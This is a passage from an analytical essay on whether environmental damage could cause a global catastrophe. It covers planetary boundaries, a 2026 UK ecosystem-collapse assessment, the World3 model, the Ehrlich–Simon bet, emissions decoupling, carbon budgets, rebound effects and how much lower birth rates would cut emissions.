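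A breached boundary means that conditions have left the range scientists consider safe, not that a collapse has begun, and none of the boundaries comes with an estimated probability of mass death. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian group that favours technological solutions, argued in a 2012 review that six of the nine processes have no global threshold. For instance, clearing forest in Indonesia does great harm there but does not push forests in Canada past a threshold. If that is right, the world total for each of those six is mainly a sum of regional damage, which can be terrible without being a global catastrophe.

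People also became healthier and better fed during the decades in which they crossed these limits. In 2010 the ecologist Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues called this the environmentalist's paradox. Technology may have made people less dependent on nature, or food production may matter enough to outweigh other losses. The worrying possibility is that the harm has already occurred but people have yet to feel it, which evidence of rising welfare cannot rule out.

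In one example from the 2026 assessment, heat, drought and fire weaken the forests and soils that absorb a share of the carbon dioxide people emit. Boris Sakschewski, a lead author, said that the planet "may be losing its buffering capacity". If he is right, the same emissions will cause more warming than models project, which would make Ord's argument less reassuring.

### Collapsing ecosystems and the food supply

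The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) is the most detailed official attempt to trace the effects of ecological damage on people. Ministers planned to release it in October 2025 but published it in January 2026 only after a freedom of information request. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* (2026) reports that officials held it back because its conclusions were "too negative".

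The assessors considered a reasonable worst case and judged the start of collapse in seven ecosystems a "realistic possibility", a term from intelligence analysis that means a chance of about 40% to just under 50%. By collapse they meant irreversible change, such as the Amazon turning into dry savannah.

| Ecosystem | Collapse could start from | Time it would take | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
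| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal forests, Russia | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Boreal forests, Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
| Congo rainforest | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

Some thresholds may be close, including the Amazon's. The assessors thought that clearing 20% to 25% of the forest, combined with warming and fires, would probably make it collapse, and they estimated that people had already cleared 17%. A collapse that began in 2050 would finish between 2100 and 2150. That leaves time to adapt, but one generation could make inevitable a loss that a later generation would bear.

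The assessors had high confidence that ecosystems are degrading, moderate confidence about the human costs, and less about conflict and security. They called it "almost certain" that the failure of two or more major food-growing regions would push up world prices, but gave no probability for such a failure. Their statement that the world consumes the resources of 1.6 Earths comes from Dasgupta, so it does not independently support his argument.

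Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza (2018) were more reassuring about biodiversity. They reviewed the literature and found "growing scepticism regarding the strength of evidence" that current losses of species threaten human existence. ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their view as that civilisation would survive unless something very unlikely happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. They worried more about climate, fresh water and ocean acidification, because those have long delays and reinforcing feedbacks and directly affect food and water.

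The available figures on food partly support them. Ord uses an estimate that losing every pollinating animal would cut world crop production by only 3% to 8%, because the staple grains do not need pollinators. An 8% loss would be a severe shock, but it would not starve a tenth of humanity if countries shared the remaining food.

Countries do not always share food when harvests fail. According to the UK assessment, heat, drought and fire in 2010 destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat harvest, which was less than 2% of the world's wheat. Russia banned exports, world prices jumped, and poverty and unrest rose in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique. The assessment lists this among the many causes of the Arab Spring. The episode is good evidence that environmental damage can be a risk factor, since a small physical loss had large political effects. Those effects were still far from a global catastrophe, because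 world markets recovered within a few years.

### When several systems fail together

Perhaps no single kind of environmental damage could cause a global catastrophe, but several together might. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues try to explain how, arguing that much of the danger arises inside the global system itself. For example, trade lets a country import grain after a bad harvest, but it also exposes that country to export bans elsewhere. Shocks can then strike together or trigger one another, and each leaves societies less able to absorb the next.

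Interactions between hazards are the most plausible route from environmental damage to global catastrophe, and also the hardest to check. Researchers who study one hazard at a time could easily miss a failure caused by several together. Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a way to classify these interactions but don't estimate how likely they are to end in disaster. Links between countries also protect people, as when Australian grain makes up for a failed harvest in India. A list of ways that harm can spread does not show whether these links do more to spread it or to prevent it.

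### World3

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to calculate the combined result with a computer model called World3. The model treated the whole planet as one economy and simulated it from 1900 to 2100.

World3 tracks a few stocks, or quantities that build up or run down over time. The main ones are population in four age groups, industrial capital such as factories, service capital such as hospitals, farmland and its fertility, non-renewable resources, and long-lasting pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Deaths and the wearing out of machines counteract this growth. Industry also supplies fertiliser and medicine, which raise food output and lengthen lives, but it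 uses up resources and adds pollution, which damages soil and health about twenty years later.

The collapse in the model's standard run starts with resources. As they run out, industry must devote a larger share of its capital, $f$, to extracting what is left. Leaving out some details, industrial capital $K$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = \frac{s(1-f)}{3} - \frac{1}{14}$$

where $s$ is the share of industrial output that becomes new industrial capital. The 3 means that three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, and the 14 is the lifetime of capital in years. Suppose $s$ is 35%. While more than 60% of the original resources remain, World3 sets $f$ at 5% and capital grows by 3.9% a year. With 40% left, $f$ is 20% and growth slows to 2.2%. With 30% left, $f$ jumps to 50% and capital shrinks by 1.3% a year. Fertiliser, food and medicine then decline as well, and the population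 falls because deaths rise.

Delays make the model overshoot its limits before it falls back. Factories and large young generations exist for decades after the conditions that produced them have gone, and by the time pollution damages the soil, industry has emitted twenty more years of it. Larger reserves don't help much either. If a resource would last $R$ years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate $r$, it lasts

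$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + rR)}{r}$$

years. At 4% growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources in World3, growth continued for longer and then collapsed because of pollution.

*The Limits to Growth* also tested the two levers in its World3 model. Holding population constant from 1975 did not prevent collapse, because industry kept growing. Holding both population and industrial capital constant was not enough without recycling, pollution control and longer-lasting goods. With all of these measures, the model stayed stable to 2100, but not if they began in 2000. So in World3, neither population policy nor limits on consumption can replace cleaner technology.

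*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) notes that defenders of the method cite the many runs that end in collapse under varying assumptions. Their number is less persuasive than it sounds because every run shares the same structure. Growth is exponential, while in most runs limits are fixed or technology improves in single steps. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by one or two per cent every year and found that collapse was postponed indefinitely. The disagreement is about whether such progress can continue, which World3 cannot settle because it assumes an answer.

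Gaya Herrington (2021) compared World3 with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. Two scenarios fitted best: one with doubled resources, which ended in a collapse from pollution, and one with very fast technological progress, in which growth stopped without a full collapse. The scenario with deliberate limits on population and industry fitted worst. The scenarios diverge clearly only around 2020, so data up to that point could not show which future the world is heading for. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and again found a peak and decline within decades, but they kept the model structure that produces this pattern.

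The reasons for any decline will be a clearer test. If the world's population peaks in the 2050s, as some economists expect, a graph of the total will look much like a World3 run. But the population in the model's collapse falls because people die younger, whereas actual growth is slowing because women are having fewer children, and life expectancy is still rising.

### The famines that did not come

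Predictions of disaster from population growth have been badly wrong before. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, many of them in countries where war or government policy had cut off food. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new short-stemmed varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation. India now has about 900 million more people than when Ehrlich wrote, and it exports rice. Ehrlich later pointed out, correctly, that chronic hunger had continued to kill large numbers of people, and he argued that his book had been too optimistic about the long run.

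Ehrlich's mistake was to treat yields as nearly fixed when the new varieties were already in the fields. Predictions of famine from soil loss or heat should allow for similar improvements in farming. But his error does not show that every such warning is wrong. Famine did not come partly because governments and foundations took the danger seriously and paid for plant breeding and irrigation. That success also caused some of today's damage, since fertiliser flows are among the four planetary boundaries in the high-risk zone.

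### The bet on metal prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who held that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich, Holdren and the physicist John Harte chose five metals and bought, on paper, $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If they cost less, the three would pay him.

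World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost nearly 58% of its value. Users had found substitutes, such as glass fibre for copper telephone cables, and an international cartel that had kept tin prices high broke down.

Simon was also lucky with the timing, because metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation and oil shocks of the 1970s. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski applied the same terms to every ten-year period over roughly a century and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Most of those periods overlap, so a single long boom can decide many of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011, after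 Chinese demand had pushed prices up.

Metal prices depend heavily on business cycles, so one decade of prices is weak evidence about scarcity over a century. The bet also concerned the wrong kind of resource for judging catastrophic risk. Mines have owners, and when copper becomes scarce its price rises, which gives people a financial reason to find more or use less, but no such price protects the atmosphere or the high seas.

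Ehrlich seems to have recognised this. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends such as average temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and cropland per person. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and compared their offer to betting on the condition of the track instead of the athletes' performances. Over the following decade the world warmed, as Ehrlich and Schneider had expected, and average life expectancy rose, as Simon had expected.

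## Can output grow while environmental damage falls?

Cleaner technology can prevent a catastrophe by itself only if environmental damage falls worldwide while output keeps growing. Each country's footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports, has to shrink along with the emissions inside its borders, because a country can cut its domestic emissions by importing steel instead of making it. The fall also has to come soon enough. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries and extinct species never return, so damage keeps adding up for as long as the pressure lasts.

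### Carbon dioxide emissions in 2026

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, publishes a yearly count of the world's emissions. Its latest release, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), projects that fossil fuels and cement will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Most of the fall comes from oil, where emissions are projected to drop 1.9% after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz. Coal emissions are projected to rise 0.6%.

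Clearing and burning land adds another 5.1 billion tonnes of CO2, which takes the total to a record 43.3 billion. A strong El Niño dried out south-east Asia in 2026, and peat fires there pushed land emissions up. If land emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen slightly to about 42.6 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

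Changes this small are within the margin of error. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts land emissions in 2025 at about 4.4 billion tonnes, give or take 2.6 billion. Estimates of how much fossil emissions grew in 2025 also differ, partly because they cover different sources. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives 1.2%, *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu et al., 2026) gives 0.7%, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives about 0.5%, or 185 million tonnes. Glen Peters, a Global Carbon Project researcher, said that "a drop in emissions in one year is not a peak" unless structural change drives it.

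Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, down from 1.7% a year in the previous decade. World output grew by roughly 3% a year in both decades, so emissions per unit of output fell by about 1.3% a year in the first and 2.6% a year in the second. This is still relative decoupling, but it is close to absolute decoupling.

Solar power, wind power and electric cars explain much of the change. According to the *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, their growth in 2026 avoids about 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions, two thirds of the roughly 0.75 billion tonnes that rising demand would otherwise have added. Clean technology would have to expand 50% faster to hold emissions level, and more than four times as fast to cut fossil emissions by 4% a year. If demand grew half as fast, clean technology expanding at its present pace would bring emissions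 down, but only by about 0.1 billion tonnes a year.

### Countries that cut emissions while growing

Ten years ago, most of the evidence supported the sceptics. *Is Decoupling GDP Growth from Environmental Impact Possible?* (2016) argued that GDP cannot grow forever without using more energy and materials. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* (2020) reviewed the literature and found ample evidence that sustained absolute decoupling had not yet happened. Data up to 2018 looked a little better. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (2024) fitted curves to data from 164 countries and found that in 49 of them, with a fifth of the world's people, emissions per person had most recently moved in the opposite direction to income. Not all of these are green successes, since the 49 include North Korea and Burundi, and the same pattern appears when incomes fall and emissions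 rise.

CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. From 2019 to 2025, 59 economies did so, although some of those trends are too short to be reliable. Deng and colleagues found that power stations worldwide emitted 0.9% less in 2025 than in 2024, though that is only one year of decline.

The 40 economies produce only 26% of fossil emissions. China produces 32%, so it is not among them. Its emissions are expected to fall by 0.9% in 2026, after two years of slow growth, while India's are expected to rise by 4.4%. The sceptics are therefore still right about the world total, and whether that changes depends mostly on Asia's emissions.

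National counts like these cover only emissions inside each country's borders. Britain's territorial greenhouse gas emissions halved between 1990 and 2022, largely because it stopped burning coal for electricity, while its economy grew by nearly 80%. In 2022 it emitted about 4.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person at home, but its footprint, which adds emissions from imports and subtracts those from exports, was 6.9 tonnes per person (Vogel and Hickel, 2023, *Is green growth happening?*).

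Britain's footprint is almost 50% larger than its territorial emissions, but both are falling. From 2013 to 2019, territorial emissions fell by a little over 4% a year and the footprint by 3.1%, while the economy grew by about 2% a year. Moving industry abroad therefore explains some of Britain's progress but not most of it. The footprint figure leaves out farming, land clearing, and international flights and shipping, so it understates the emissions of a country whose residents fly often.

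### How fast emissions would have to fall

Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted, so climate scientists calculate a remaining carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit with a given chance (here 50%) of staying below a temperature limit. CSIRO gives budgets of 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. If yearly emissions start at $E$ and fall at a constant rate $r$, all future emissions add up to $E/r$. To stay within a budget $B$, the world therefore needs

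$$r = \frac{E}{B}$$

With $E$ at 43.3 billion tonnes, emissions must fall by about 4% a year to keep warming below 2°C and 8% a year to keep it below 1.7°C. The 1.5°C limit would require a fall of about 25% a year, which is not realistic. The pandemic cut fossil emissions by 5.7% in 2020, the largest fall in CSIRO's record since 1960, and the financial crisis cut them by 1.5% in 2009. Keeping warming below 2°C therefore requires a fall nearly three quarters as large as the pandemic's every year for decades, while the economy grows. If output grows by 3% a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by about 7% a year, almost three times as fast as in the past decade.

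The worst climate risks come at higher temperatures, which the world could avoid with slower emissions cuts. CSIRO's carbon budget is 885 billion tonnes larger for 2°C than for 1.5°C. If the budget kept growing at that rate up to 3°C, it would reach about 2,800 billion tonnes, and cutting emissions by 1.5% a year would be enough to stay within it. That rate may not hold, because warming could reduce how much carbon forests and soils absorb. A 50% chance of staying below 3°C is also little protection against a disaster. Still, technology is much closer to preventing extreme warming than to meeting the 2015 Paris Agreement targets.

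### Sharing the carbon budget between countries

Jefim Vogel, an ecological economist at Leeds, and Jason Hickel, an anthropologist who favours degrowth, asked whether rich countries are decoupling fast enough to do their part. They divided the global carbon budget remaining in 2020 among countries according to their average share of world population from 2020 to 2050. They then subtracted each country's carbon footprint for 2020 to 2022 and drew a smooth path for its future emissions. The path starts at the country's recent trend, steepens to a constant yearly cut, and uses up exactly what is left of its share.

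Vogel and Hickel examined 36 high-income countries and found that only 11, including Germany, France, Canada and Britain, had steadily cut their carbon footprints from 2013 to 2019 while GDP grew every year. Those 11 cut emissions by an average of 1.6% a year. To stay within their shares of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, they would have needed cuts of 30% a year by 2025. Britain came closest, but it would still have had to increase its annual cuts from 3.1% to 16%. At their actual pace, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their shares in the process. Vogel and Hickel concluded that this growth should not be called green.

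The result is similar but milder for the 1.7°C target, which required cuts to be eight times as fast by 2025. Cuts have not sped up. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions in 2026 to fall by 1.5% in the European Union and 1.3% in the United States.

The required rates depend heavily on how countries divide the budget. In a simplified version of the test with the 2026 budgets, the 1.7°C budget of 510 billion tonnes, shared equally among 8.3 billion people, gives each person about 61 tonnes. A Briton with a footprint of 6.9 tonnes a year would use that up in nine years, and someone who emits 15 tonnes a year, roughly the American level, in four. If every country instead cut emissions by the same percentage, each would face the rate required of the world as a whole.

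| Warming limit | Same percentage cut everywhere | Equal share per person: Britain (6.9 tonnes) | Equal share per person: 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 25% a year | 32% a year | 56% a year |
| 1.7°C | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| 2°C | 4% | 5% | 11% |

Equal percentage cuts favour countries that have polluted heavily, and few people outside rich countries would call them fair. Vogel and Hickel regard equal shares per person as the minimum for fairness. A stricter rule would also count emissions since the industrial revolution, which would leave Britain with no emissions budget.

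A sharing rule sets how much each country owes in emissions cuts, but those cuts can be made in other countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in India slows warming as much as a tonne avoided in Belgium, and Belgium could pay for the cut in India. Vogel and Hickel's test therefore shows convincingly that rich countries are not making a fair share of cuts at home, but it does not show that the world economy can't grow while warming stays below 2°C.

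It also sets a standard that would be hard to meet by cutting consumption. If output in the 11 countries shrank by 3% a year instead of growing by 2%, and technology kept improving at the same pace, emissions would fall by about 6.4% a year instead of 1.6%. That would meet Britain's equal share for 2°C, but it is far below 30%. Vogel and Hickel reject this kind of arithmetic because they would cut the most polluting goods first (large cars, flights, industrial meat) and accept whatever happens to GDP. Emissions might then fall faster than output. Yet they concede that detailed plans of this sort for Britain, France and Germany still fall short of those countries' shares for 1.5°C.

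Corinne Le Quéré, who led a study that appeared alongside the 2026 count, is more hopeful about technology than Vogel and Hickel. She thinks a further acceleration of clean energy could start global emissions falling "within a few years", though she and her colleagues found that the present pace is too slow for a lasting decline.

### Materials, land, water and species

Carbon emissions are the easiest damage to cut while output grows, because people can make energy without carbon, whereas materials have no such substitute. World material extraction has grown more slowly than output since 1970, but it has still grown, which is only relative decoupling. Some rich countries appear to have done better, but much of that improvement disappears in footprint accounts, which include the materials used to make imports. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) showed that when a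 country's GDP is 10% higher, its material footprint is on average about 6% higher. Vogel and Hickel likewise see little evidence that rich countries have cut their material footprints by enough while growing.

The trend for farmland is better. Cropland grew by only 16% between the early 1960s and the mid-2000s, while world GDP grew almost fivefold and population roughly doubled. Since 2001 there has even been slight absolute decoupling, with total farmland shrinking by about 2%, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, because pasture shrank by more than cropland grew.

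However, pasture abandoned in Europe does not replace rainforest cleared in Borneo, even though the two cancel out in world totals. The Global Carbon Project estimates that permanent deforestation still emits 3.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that new forests offset only about half of it. Net emissions from land were nevertheless 21% lower on average in 2016–25 than in the decade before. Some of the saving in land also came from heavier use of fertiliser, which moved the damage into rivers and seas.

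The United Nations estimates that freshwater use has risen by a little under 1% a year over the past four decades, much more slowly than output. The United States withdrew less water in 2015 than in 1970, though its economy was more than three times as large. But water shortages are local, so using less water in Ohio does not slow the fall of the water table in Punjab.

Extinction risk has risen as output has grown. The Red List Index, which tracks the extinction risk of species in groups such as birds, mammals and corals, worsened by about 12% between 1993 and 2024. Even if land clearing and hunting declined every year, they would still push species towards extinction, just more slowly.

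| Pressure | World trend | Decoupling so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide | Near its record, growth much slower | Relative; absolute in 40 economies |
| Carbon dioxide from land use | 21% lower over the past decade, up in 2026 | Absolute, but uncertain |
| Materials | About 3.5 times the 1970 level | Relative |
| Cropland | Still growing slowly | Relative |
| All farmland | Down about 2% since 2001 | Absolute, slight |
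| Fresh water | Up by just under 1% a year | Relative |
| Extinction risk | Still rising | None |

### The rebound effect

Technology saves less than engineers expect, because people respond to it. A more efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, so its owner drives further, and may spend the rest of the saving on a flight. Across the whole economy, lower demand for fuel brings its price down and other buyers use more, while firms with lower costs expand. Economists measure this rebound effect as

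$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{actual energy saving}}{\text{expected energy saving}}$$

If a new kind of furnace is expected to cut energy use by 20% but cuts it by only 8%, the rebound, or the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 60%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, greater efficiency increases energy use, as the economist William Stanley Jevons thought had happened with coal in Victorian Britain.

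The rebound effect is fairly small for a single household, perhaps 10% to 30% for driving and heating in rich countries, but much larger for whole economies. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. In the same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern used monthly and quarterly data to estimate a rebound of roughly 100% after four years in the United States. The two results come from very different methods, and all such estimates rely on strong assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. If rebound were 100% everywhere, it would be hard to explain why Britain uses less energy than in 2000 with a larger economy, though the loss of heavy industry accounts for part of that.

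The past fall in energy use per unit of GDP already includes rebound, because it is calculated from the energy people actually used. Subtracting rebound again would count it twice. Rebound does undermine forecasts that add up the savings engineers think are possible. It mostly affects efficiency gains rather than switches to cleaner energy. When a wind farm replaces a coal plant and people use a little more electricity because it is cheap, the extra power adds hardly any carbon. A carbon price can also limit rebound by keeping dirty energy expensive.

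### When technology does most of the work

If the forecasts of cleaner technology come true, population and affluence might hardly matter. Engström and Kolk (2024) tested this in *Projecting environmental impacts with varying population, affluence and technology using IPAT* by running different paths for each factor through the IPAT identity, separately for greenhouse gases and cropland.

On the middle path, which uses United Nations and IPCC projections, population in 2100 is 1.32 times its 2020 level and income per person is 4.54 times its 2020 level, so output is about six times as large. Three methods are used to project technology. The first extends past trends. The second uses the statistical model of Dietz and Rosa, with exponents from earlier studies. The third divides published forecasts of emissions and cropland by projected output to get the impact per unit of output that they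 imply. By the third method, greenhouse gases per unit of output fall to 6% of their 2020 level by 2100, and cropland per unit of output falls to 19%.

| Impact in 2100 (2020 = 1) | Middle path | 10% fewer people | UN low fertility | Fertility stays at 2022 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, published forecasts | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Cropland, published forecasts | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 2.09 |
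| Climate, statistical model | 3.28 | 2.91 | 2.12 | 6.56 |
| Cropland, statistical model | 2.80 | 2.53 | 1.91 | 5.17 |

In the forecasts, 10% fewer people means about 10% less emissions and cropland, because impact is proportional to population in IPAT. The smaller population saves 3% of today's emissions, since emissions have already fallen by nearly two thirds in the forecast. It saves 11% of today's cropland area, which is most of the forecast expansion. Engström and Kolk conclude that population and affluence are "relatively irrelevant" for climate change if technology improves this much, but that both will probably still matter for land.

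Population probably affects land use more than income does. The forecast rows treat 10% less income exactly like 10% fewer people, but someone whose income falls by 10% does not eat 10% less. In the statistical model, which allows for this, a 10% smaller population reduces cropland by about 10%, while 10% lower income reduces it by only 5%. Dasgupta's comparison of footprints across countries also suggested that population matters more.

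The statistical model's climate figures are too pessimistic because its emissions per unit of output fall by only about 0.75% a year, far slower than they have actually fallen. In the model, only rising income lowers emissions per unit of output, and a larger population raises them slightly.

Engström and Kolk's first method overstates how fast greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output are falling, apparently because its GDP figures include inflation. Those figures show world GDP growing by 4.6% a year from 1990 to 2019, when real growth was about 3%. Extending the trend from those years, they find that emissions per unit of output fall by 3% a year and total emissions halve by 2100. Measured against real GDP, emissions per unit of output fell by only about 1.5% a year. If that rate continued, total emissions in 2100 would be about 80% higher than in 2020.

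Past trends alone do not make population and affluence irrelevant to the climate. The published forecasts do make them irrelevant, but they require emissions per unit of output to fall by about 3.5% a year for eighty years, more than twice the rate from 1990 to 2019. Over the past decade, carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output fell by 2.6% a year. Even a 3.5% annual decline would leave a third of today's emissions in 2100 and lead to about 2.7°C of warming, and each tonne emitted before then would add as much to warming as a tonne emitted at the end.

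## How much would lower birth rates reduce environmental damage, and when?

If clean technology spreads as fast as the most hopeful forecasts assume, a smaller population would make little difference to the climate. Those forecasts may be wrong, so several researchers have estimated how much lower birth rates would reduce emissions or warming. Some expect slower population growth to deliver up to 29% of the emissions cuts the world needs by 2050. Others expect even a difference of billions of people to change warming by less than a tenth of a degree. They disagree mainly because birth rates take decades to change the size of a population, and emissions per person may fall a lot in that time.

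### The large estimates

O'Neill, Dalton and colleagues (2010), in *Global demographic trends and future carbon emissions*, estimated that slower population growth could provide 16% to 29% of the emissions cuts needed by 2050 to avoid dangerous climate change. They used a computer model to compare emissions under faster and slower population growth. The model sorted households by age, size and whether they lived in a town, because each kind of household works and spends differently. Its household data came from surveys in 34 countries with 61% of the world's people, according to *Population trends* (2010), an account from UCAR, the American consortium that runs O'Neill's laboratory.

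The percentages are shares of the needed cuts, so they are higher than they would be as shares of total emissions. Suppose emissions in 2050 would otherwise be 100 units and the safe level were 40. The needed cut would be 60 units. A smaller population that provided 16% to 29% of that cut would save about 10 to 17 units, or 10% to 17% of total emissions.

The study's low path had 7.4 billion people in 2050, against about 9 billion in the United Nations' main projection at the time (E&E News, 2010). The world already has 8.3 billion people, so it can no longer follow that path. In the United Nations' 2024 projections, the low scenario has about 10% fewer people in the 2050s than the main one, a little over half the gap that O'Neill and colleagues used. O'Neill called slower population growth "neither a silver bullet nor a red herring" (Parker, 2010, *Brian O'Neill*).

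The economist David Rosnick estimated, in work published by the Washington think tank CEPR (2014), that an extra percentage point of population growth every year until 2100 would be associated with about 1.1°C more warming. But a percentage point is more than the world's entire growth rate today. Over 85 years, it would make the population 2.3 times as large as it would otherwise be, which is more than any plausible change in births could do.

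Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, tried to account for the objection that people with fewer children may grow richer and pollute more, which applies to all such estimates. They started with Dietz and Rosa's statistical version of IPAT, but used yearly changes within about 150 countries between 1950 and 2010. This removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as climate or coal deposits. A 1% increase in population raised carbon dioxide emissions by 1.44%, while a 1% increase in income per person raised them by only 0.23%.

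Casey and Galor then reduced births in an existing economic model of Nigeria from the United Nations' medium projection to its low one. By 2055, income per person was 10% higher and emissions were 10% lower than under the medium projection. By 2100, income per person was 15% higher and emissions were 35% lower. They concluded that population policy could avoid the usual trade-off between economic growth and limiting climate change, and that countries might adopt it without waiting for others to act, because the domestic economic benefits would cover its cost.

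The exponents are too uncertain to support the conclusion. After Casey and Galor controlled for changes that affected all countries in a given year, population and income explained only about 2% of the remaining variation in emissions growth. There is also no obvious reason why extra output should pollute six times as much when it comes from more people as when it comes from richer ones. If emissions rose in proportion to both population and income, as IPAT assumes, the same change in Nigerian births would cut emissions by about a sixth. Casey and Galor did not claim that population policy would solve climate change. They noted that wealthy countries, China and Russia emit a great deal although their populations grow slowly, and that nobody had yet extended the calculation to the whole world.

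### The carbon legacy of a child

The largest estimates in the debate are for the effect of a single birth. In *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009), Murtaugh and Schlax proposed that parents are responsible for their descendants' emissions in proportion to how closely they are related. Each parent is assigned half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, an eighth of each great-grandchild's, and so on.

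For an American woman, one child who lives 80 years adds 40 years of emissions to her account. If every descendant has 1.85 children, each new generation has 1.85 times as many people, each counted at half the weight, so it adds 0.925 times as much as the one before. The sum is

$$40 + 40(0.925) + 40(0.925)^2 + \dots = \frac{40}{1-0.925} \approx 530$$

years. Murtaugh and Schlax simulated 10,000 family trees, allowing for women who die before they have children, and got 470. Multiplying by American emissions of 20 tonnes per person gives about 9,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per child, nearly six times what the mother emits in her own life. The figure for a child in Bangladesh is 56 tonnes.

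More than half of the 9,400 tonnes comes from people who will be born after 2200, and the calculation assumes that they will emit as much as Americans did in 2005. Murtaugh and Schlax found that the total shrinks to 562 tonnes if emissions per person fall steadily to half a tonne a year by 2100, and grows to 12,730 tonnes if they rise by half. Americans now emit about 15 tonnes each a year, slightly less than the roughly 16 tonnes that the falling path, which Murtaugh and Schlax called optimistic, assumes for 2026.

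Murtaugh and Schlax also compared the legacy with the savings from everyday changes. A woman who drove less, bought a more efficient car, replaced her windows, light bulbs and refrigerator, and recycled would save about 486 tonnes over her life, compared with 18,882 tonnes for two children. The comparison is lopsided because it counts her own savings over one lifetime but her descendants' emissions over centuries.

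The method also counts the same tonne of emissions many times. If a woman drives to work in 2060, the emissions belong fully to her, half to each of her parents and a quarter to each of her grandparents. Adding people's totals together therefore can't show how much a fall in births would reduce emissions, though the method may be a fair way to think about one person's moral responsibility. Murtaugh told Terra, his university's magazine, that the results held "if you accept our method of accounting".

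In 2017 Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas still used the legacy figures for their widely quoted estimate that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes a year. They divided the legacies for the United States, Russia and Japan by the parent's life expectancy and averaged the three results, using the versions that assume emissions per person never fall.

### How slowly numbers respond

Even drastic changes in births take a long time to shrink a population. In *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) estimated how long. They divided the world's women into one-year age groups and moved each group forward a year at a time, subtracting deaths and adding births. They then changed the birth and death rates and compared the results for 2100.

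| What happens | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Birth and death rates stay as in 2013 | 10.4 billion |
| Fertility falls slowly to 2 children by 2100 and people live longer | 10.35 billion |
| Half a billion people die in a war or pandemic from 2056 | about 10 billion |
| Two billion people die from 2056 | 8.4 billion |
| No unplanned births | 7.3 billion |
| Fertility falls to 1 child by 2100 | about 7 billion |
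| Six billion people die from 2041 | 5.1 billion |
| Fertility falls to 1 child by 2045 | 3.45 billion |

If the world moved to one child per woman by 2100, the population would still grow until 2056 before falling back to its 2013 level. It would halve by 2130. The simulated catastrophes have less lasting effect than one might expect, partly because Bradshaw and Brook assumed that births would double afterwards, which they admitted was arbitrary.

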